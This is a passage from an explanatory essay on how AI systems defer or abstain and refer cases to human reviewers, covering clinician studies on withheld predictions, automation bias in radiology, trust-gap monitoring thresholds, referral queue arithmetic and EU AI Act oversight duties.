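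Every clinician first treated three patients without software and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one prediction was probably wrong. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the doubtful ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong, and a real system would choose less well.

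| Decisions about the doubtful conditions | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra omissions. Jabbour and colleagues say an omission may be the more harmful mistake in this illness.

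The comparison between the last two columns is the most reliable because people were randomly assigned to those groups. The "no software" column is weaker evidence because everyone did those cases first, and because the researchers found a selection problem in the survey after collecting the data. The rise in omissions from 31% to 42% could therefore be partly due to the study's design.

If the rise is real, clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction about pneumonia as a sign that the patient didn't have it. They may also have focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction. After the three cases without software, clinicians in this group had to tick a box confirming that the prediction withheld in a deferral could be either positive or negative, but this is weak evidence that they remembered it later. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had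 never used such tools and by only 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people.

Bondi's participants had one question per picture, so a deferral left them with no other predictions to compare, whereas Jabbour's clinicians had a partly filled list of predictions. A hospital whose software defers on one line of a report should therefore test that exact report on its own staff. The explanation that comes with the deferral also matters. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) combines the abstention and the explanation of when the software abstains into a single treatment, because users normally encounter them together.

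Another approach is to ask for the person's opinion first. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people estimated a defendant's risk before trial. A program then revealed the algorithm's score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score. But the method still needs a person for every case, so it doesn't automate any decisions.

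### Following a wrong answer

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real software may have a different error rate, and reviewers who know its record may trust it less.

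A reviewer can also classify an image correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw misleading risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate, which their classifications alone would not have shown.

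But people don't always trust software more than colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions after a first reading by either a human or software. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from software. Final accuracy was still lower with software first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the software's threshold produced more false alarms than human first readers did, and the second readers didn't correct enough of them to make up the difference.

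### A limit that is nearly always exceeded

Some designers try to monitor reliance itself. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot testbed that estimates two quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. One is the user's trust in the chatbot, H, which depends mostly on whether the user accepts its answers. The other is the chatbot's trustworthiness, M, which depends on evidence that a hidden observer enters. The program should step in with a warning, and sometimes a changed prompt, when

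|H − M| > τ.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, taking 144 recorded steps in total. The limit τ was 0.08 for hiring, 0.07 for finance and 0.06 for law. When the researchers later applied these limits to the logs, 103 of the 144 steps (72%) exceeded them. A limit of 0.15 would have brought this down to about half.

The starting values caused part of the problem. The researchers first set M to 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. Every session therefore exceeded its limit before the user had asked anything, which accounts for 15 of the 103 steps.

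Legal tasks had the strictest limit because mistakes there were thought most serious, yet they had the lowest share of steps over the limit, 64%, because the gaps were smaller. Warnings alone also did little. When users seemed to trust the chatbot too much, a warning left the estimate of their trust unchanged in 21 of 26 steps. The sample is small and the observer chose when to intervene, so these figures are better evidence about the testbed than about users.

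Raising the limit to 0.15 would reduce the number of interventions, but 0.15 is close to the median gap of 0.148, and half of the gaps will exceed any limit set at the median. Ding and colleagues propose scaling the limit to the usual size of the gaps, or to the uncertainty in the two estimates. The first option has a drawback if a team keeps updating the scale. If the chatbot got worse and every gap doubled, the limit would double too, and the number of interventions would stay the same.

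### How long is the queue?

In CRiDiT an intervention costs only a message on a screen. Where it needs a person, the team has to compare the work with the hours available:

hours needed = referred share × daily volume × hours per review.

Suppose a hospital's software reads 500 scans in a ten-hour day and refers 16% of them, or 80, to one radiologist. At an average of six minutes each, these take 8 of the radiologist's 10 hours. Raising the referred share to almost 20% would cause long waits, because referrals arrive irregularly and idle time in a quiet hour can't be used in a busy one. If arrivals are random and review times vary as the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from referral to decision is 1/(10 − r) hours, where r is the number of referrals per hour.

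| Referred share | Referrals per hour | Radiologist's time used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 18% | 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 19% | 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 19.8% | 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |
| 22% | 11 | over 100% | grows without limit |

These are long-run averages in working hours. A plan that only checked whether there were enough hours would accept every row except the last.

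At 19%, a patient with a brain bleed waits an average of 1 hour 54 minutes before the radiologist opens the scan, the same as everyone else. If one referral in ten is urgent and urgent scans go first, the average wait for urgent patients falls to about 6 minutes, while the wait for the others rises to 2 hours 6 minutes. This is a very good trade if the hospital can tell which scans are urgent. The hospital referred these scans because it didn't trust their risk scores, so sorting the queue by score is dangerous. An unfamiliar scan with a wrongly low score would go to the back. Symptoms, or a note from the doctor who ordered the scan, are a better basis for priority.

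The cost rule for review zones used the same cost for every review. In a queue, each extra referral also delays the cases behind it, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of a referral depend on how busy the experts are. A hospital could apply this by narrowing the review zone when the queue is long. The drawback is that the same scan might get a radiologist's opinion at 9 a.m. and an automatic answer at 5 p.m.

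Estimates of the time saved also need checking. Bondi and colleagues calculate that deferring 1% of about 109,000 photographs a month would take at most 3 hours of human time, compared with 302 hours for looking at all of them. They get 302 hours by allowing 10 seconds per photograph, although in the same passage they allow only 1 second for easy ones. At 1 second for each easy photograph, looking at all of them would take about 33 hours, so automation would save about 30 hours a month (still about 90% of the work) rather than 299.

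Reviews can also lead to further reviews. The double-reading study cites the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which replacing one of two radiologists with software halved the number of independent readings but increased arbitration by 38%.

### What a stream of referrals does to judgment

A hospital with a long queue may ask its reviewers to work faster or longer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) notes that earlier methods treat an expert's accuracy as fixed, and proposes one that allows it to fall as work accumulates. Suppose the radiologist in the example above is right on 90% of referrals early in the day and 80% late in the day, while the software is right on 85% of some group of scans. The hospital should then refer that group early in the day and automate it late in the day, even with no queue.

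The mix of referred cases can matter too. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), deferral systems trained on unbalanced data sent people an unbalanced set of cases, and participants were less accurate on whichever class they saw most. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer, much as a test taker might doubt that five answers in a row can be "B". This last finding is exploratory. Telling reviewers that the cases may be unevenly mixed might help. So might adding some ordinary cases to the queue, though reviewing those would take up their time.

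Both results strengthen the doubt about simulations such as CoDoC's, whose readers had seen every case.

### Is a clinician a failsafe?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in *The BMJ* in May, argues that hospitals can't rely on doctors to catch the mistakes of medical AI. In its opening example, a doctor examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and thinks it is harmless, but the software rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the rating could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to write extra documentation and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer. Accepting the rating may therefore be easier for the doctor even though it is worse for the patient.

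American and European regulators and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Toro-Tobon objects that this makes doctors, who are already short of time, responsible for the safety of systems they did not build and often can't inspect. Price raises a similar concern about workloads in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) and expects the problem to be worst in poorly funded settings. Abulibdeh and colleagues call such oversight more symbolic than protective in a *Lancet* viewpoint, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026).

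Referral answers part of this objection, because reviewers look closely at a few cases instead of having to stay alert through hundreds of routine ones. But those few cases are the hard ones, and reviewers in the pathology study missed the cancer in 40% of the readings that mattered most.

The same figures are also the best argument for keeping the clinician. In the other 60% of those readings, a pathologist recognised a cancer that the software had missed. Pathologists also corrected the software's error on all three slides that it had wrongly labelled as cancer. A clinician may know things that the software doesn't. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* also notes that patients often want a doctor to oversee the software.

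Whether human review improves decisions depends on the task. According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), AI systems alone can outperform people using the same systems on tests of complex medical reasoning, though such tests cover only part of a doctor's work. If the same is true in practice for some tasks, human review of those tasks could make the average decision worse.

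Toro-Tobon's argument is therefore a convincing reason not to treat a doctor's approval as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that patients would be safer without the doctor. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that gives four conditions for useful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A hospital can use the queue calculation to check whether reviewers have enough time. It can also mix cases with known answers into their work to measure whether they catch errors.

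### The duty in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, hospitals must name qualified staff for each high-risk system who can recognise unreliable outputs and adapt the system or switch it off if necessary. The guide also recommends set procedures for overriding the software, to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept the software's answers without enough scrutiny.

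The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products under existing safety laws, such as many medical devices.

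Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could appoint a trained pathologist with full authority to overrule the software and still miss the cancers described above.

### The person who waits

For the person concerned, a referral can mean an unexplained delay or turn into a refusal that nobody decided on. A mortgage applicant whose file sits with an underwriter for six weeks may lose the house to another buyer. Jabbour's experiment suggests that a patient could similarly go without treatment because the condition seemed less likely when the software gave no prediction.

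These losses raise the average cost of a referral. In the lending example, a review cost 2 and losing a good borrower cost 10. Suppose a fifth of referred applicants give up before anyone reaches their files, and nearly all of them would have repaid. The average cost of a referral is then about 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, and the lower edge of the review zone moves from 0.02 to about 0.035. The lender should approve applicants between those scores without review. A lender that overlooks the lost borrowers will refer too many people, and its records won't reveal the mistake because applicants who give up aren't counted as wrongful refusals.

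Even the corrected figure covers only the lender's losses, not the applicant's loss of the house. An institution could also misuse abstention to deny people a service without formally refusing them.

An organisation can limit this harm by deciding in advance what happens when a review takes too long. For example, a blocked card payment could go to a second authentication step after a minute, and a scan could go to another hospital after an hour. The organisation should also count cases that lapse in the queue as refusals when it reports its error rates, and compare waiting times between groups.
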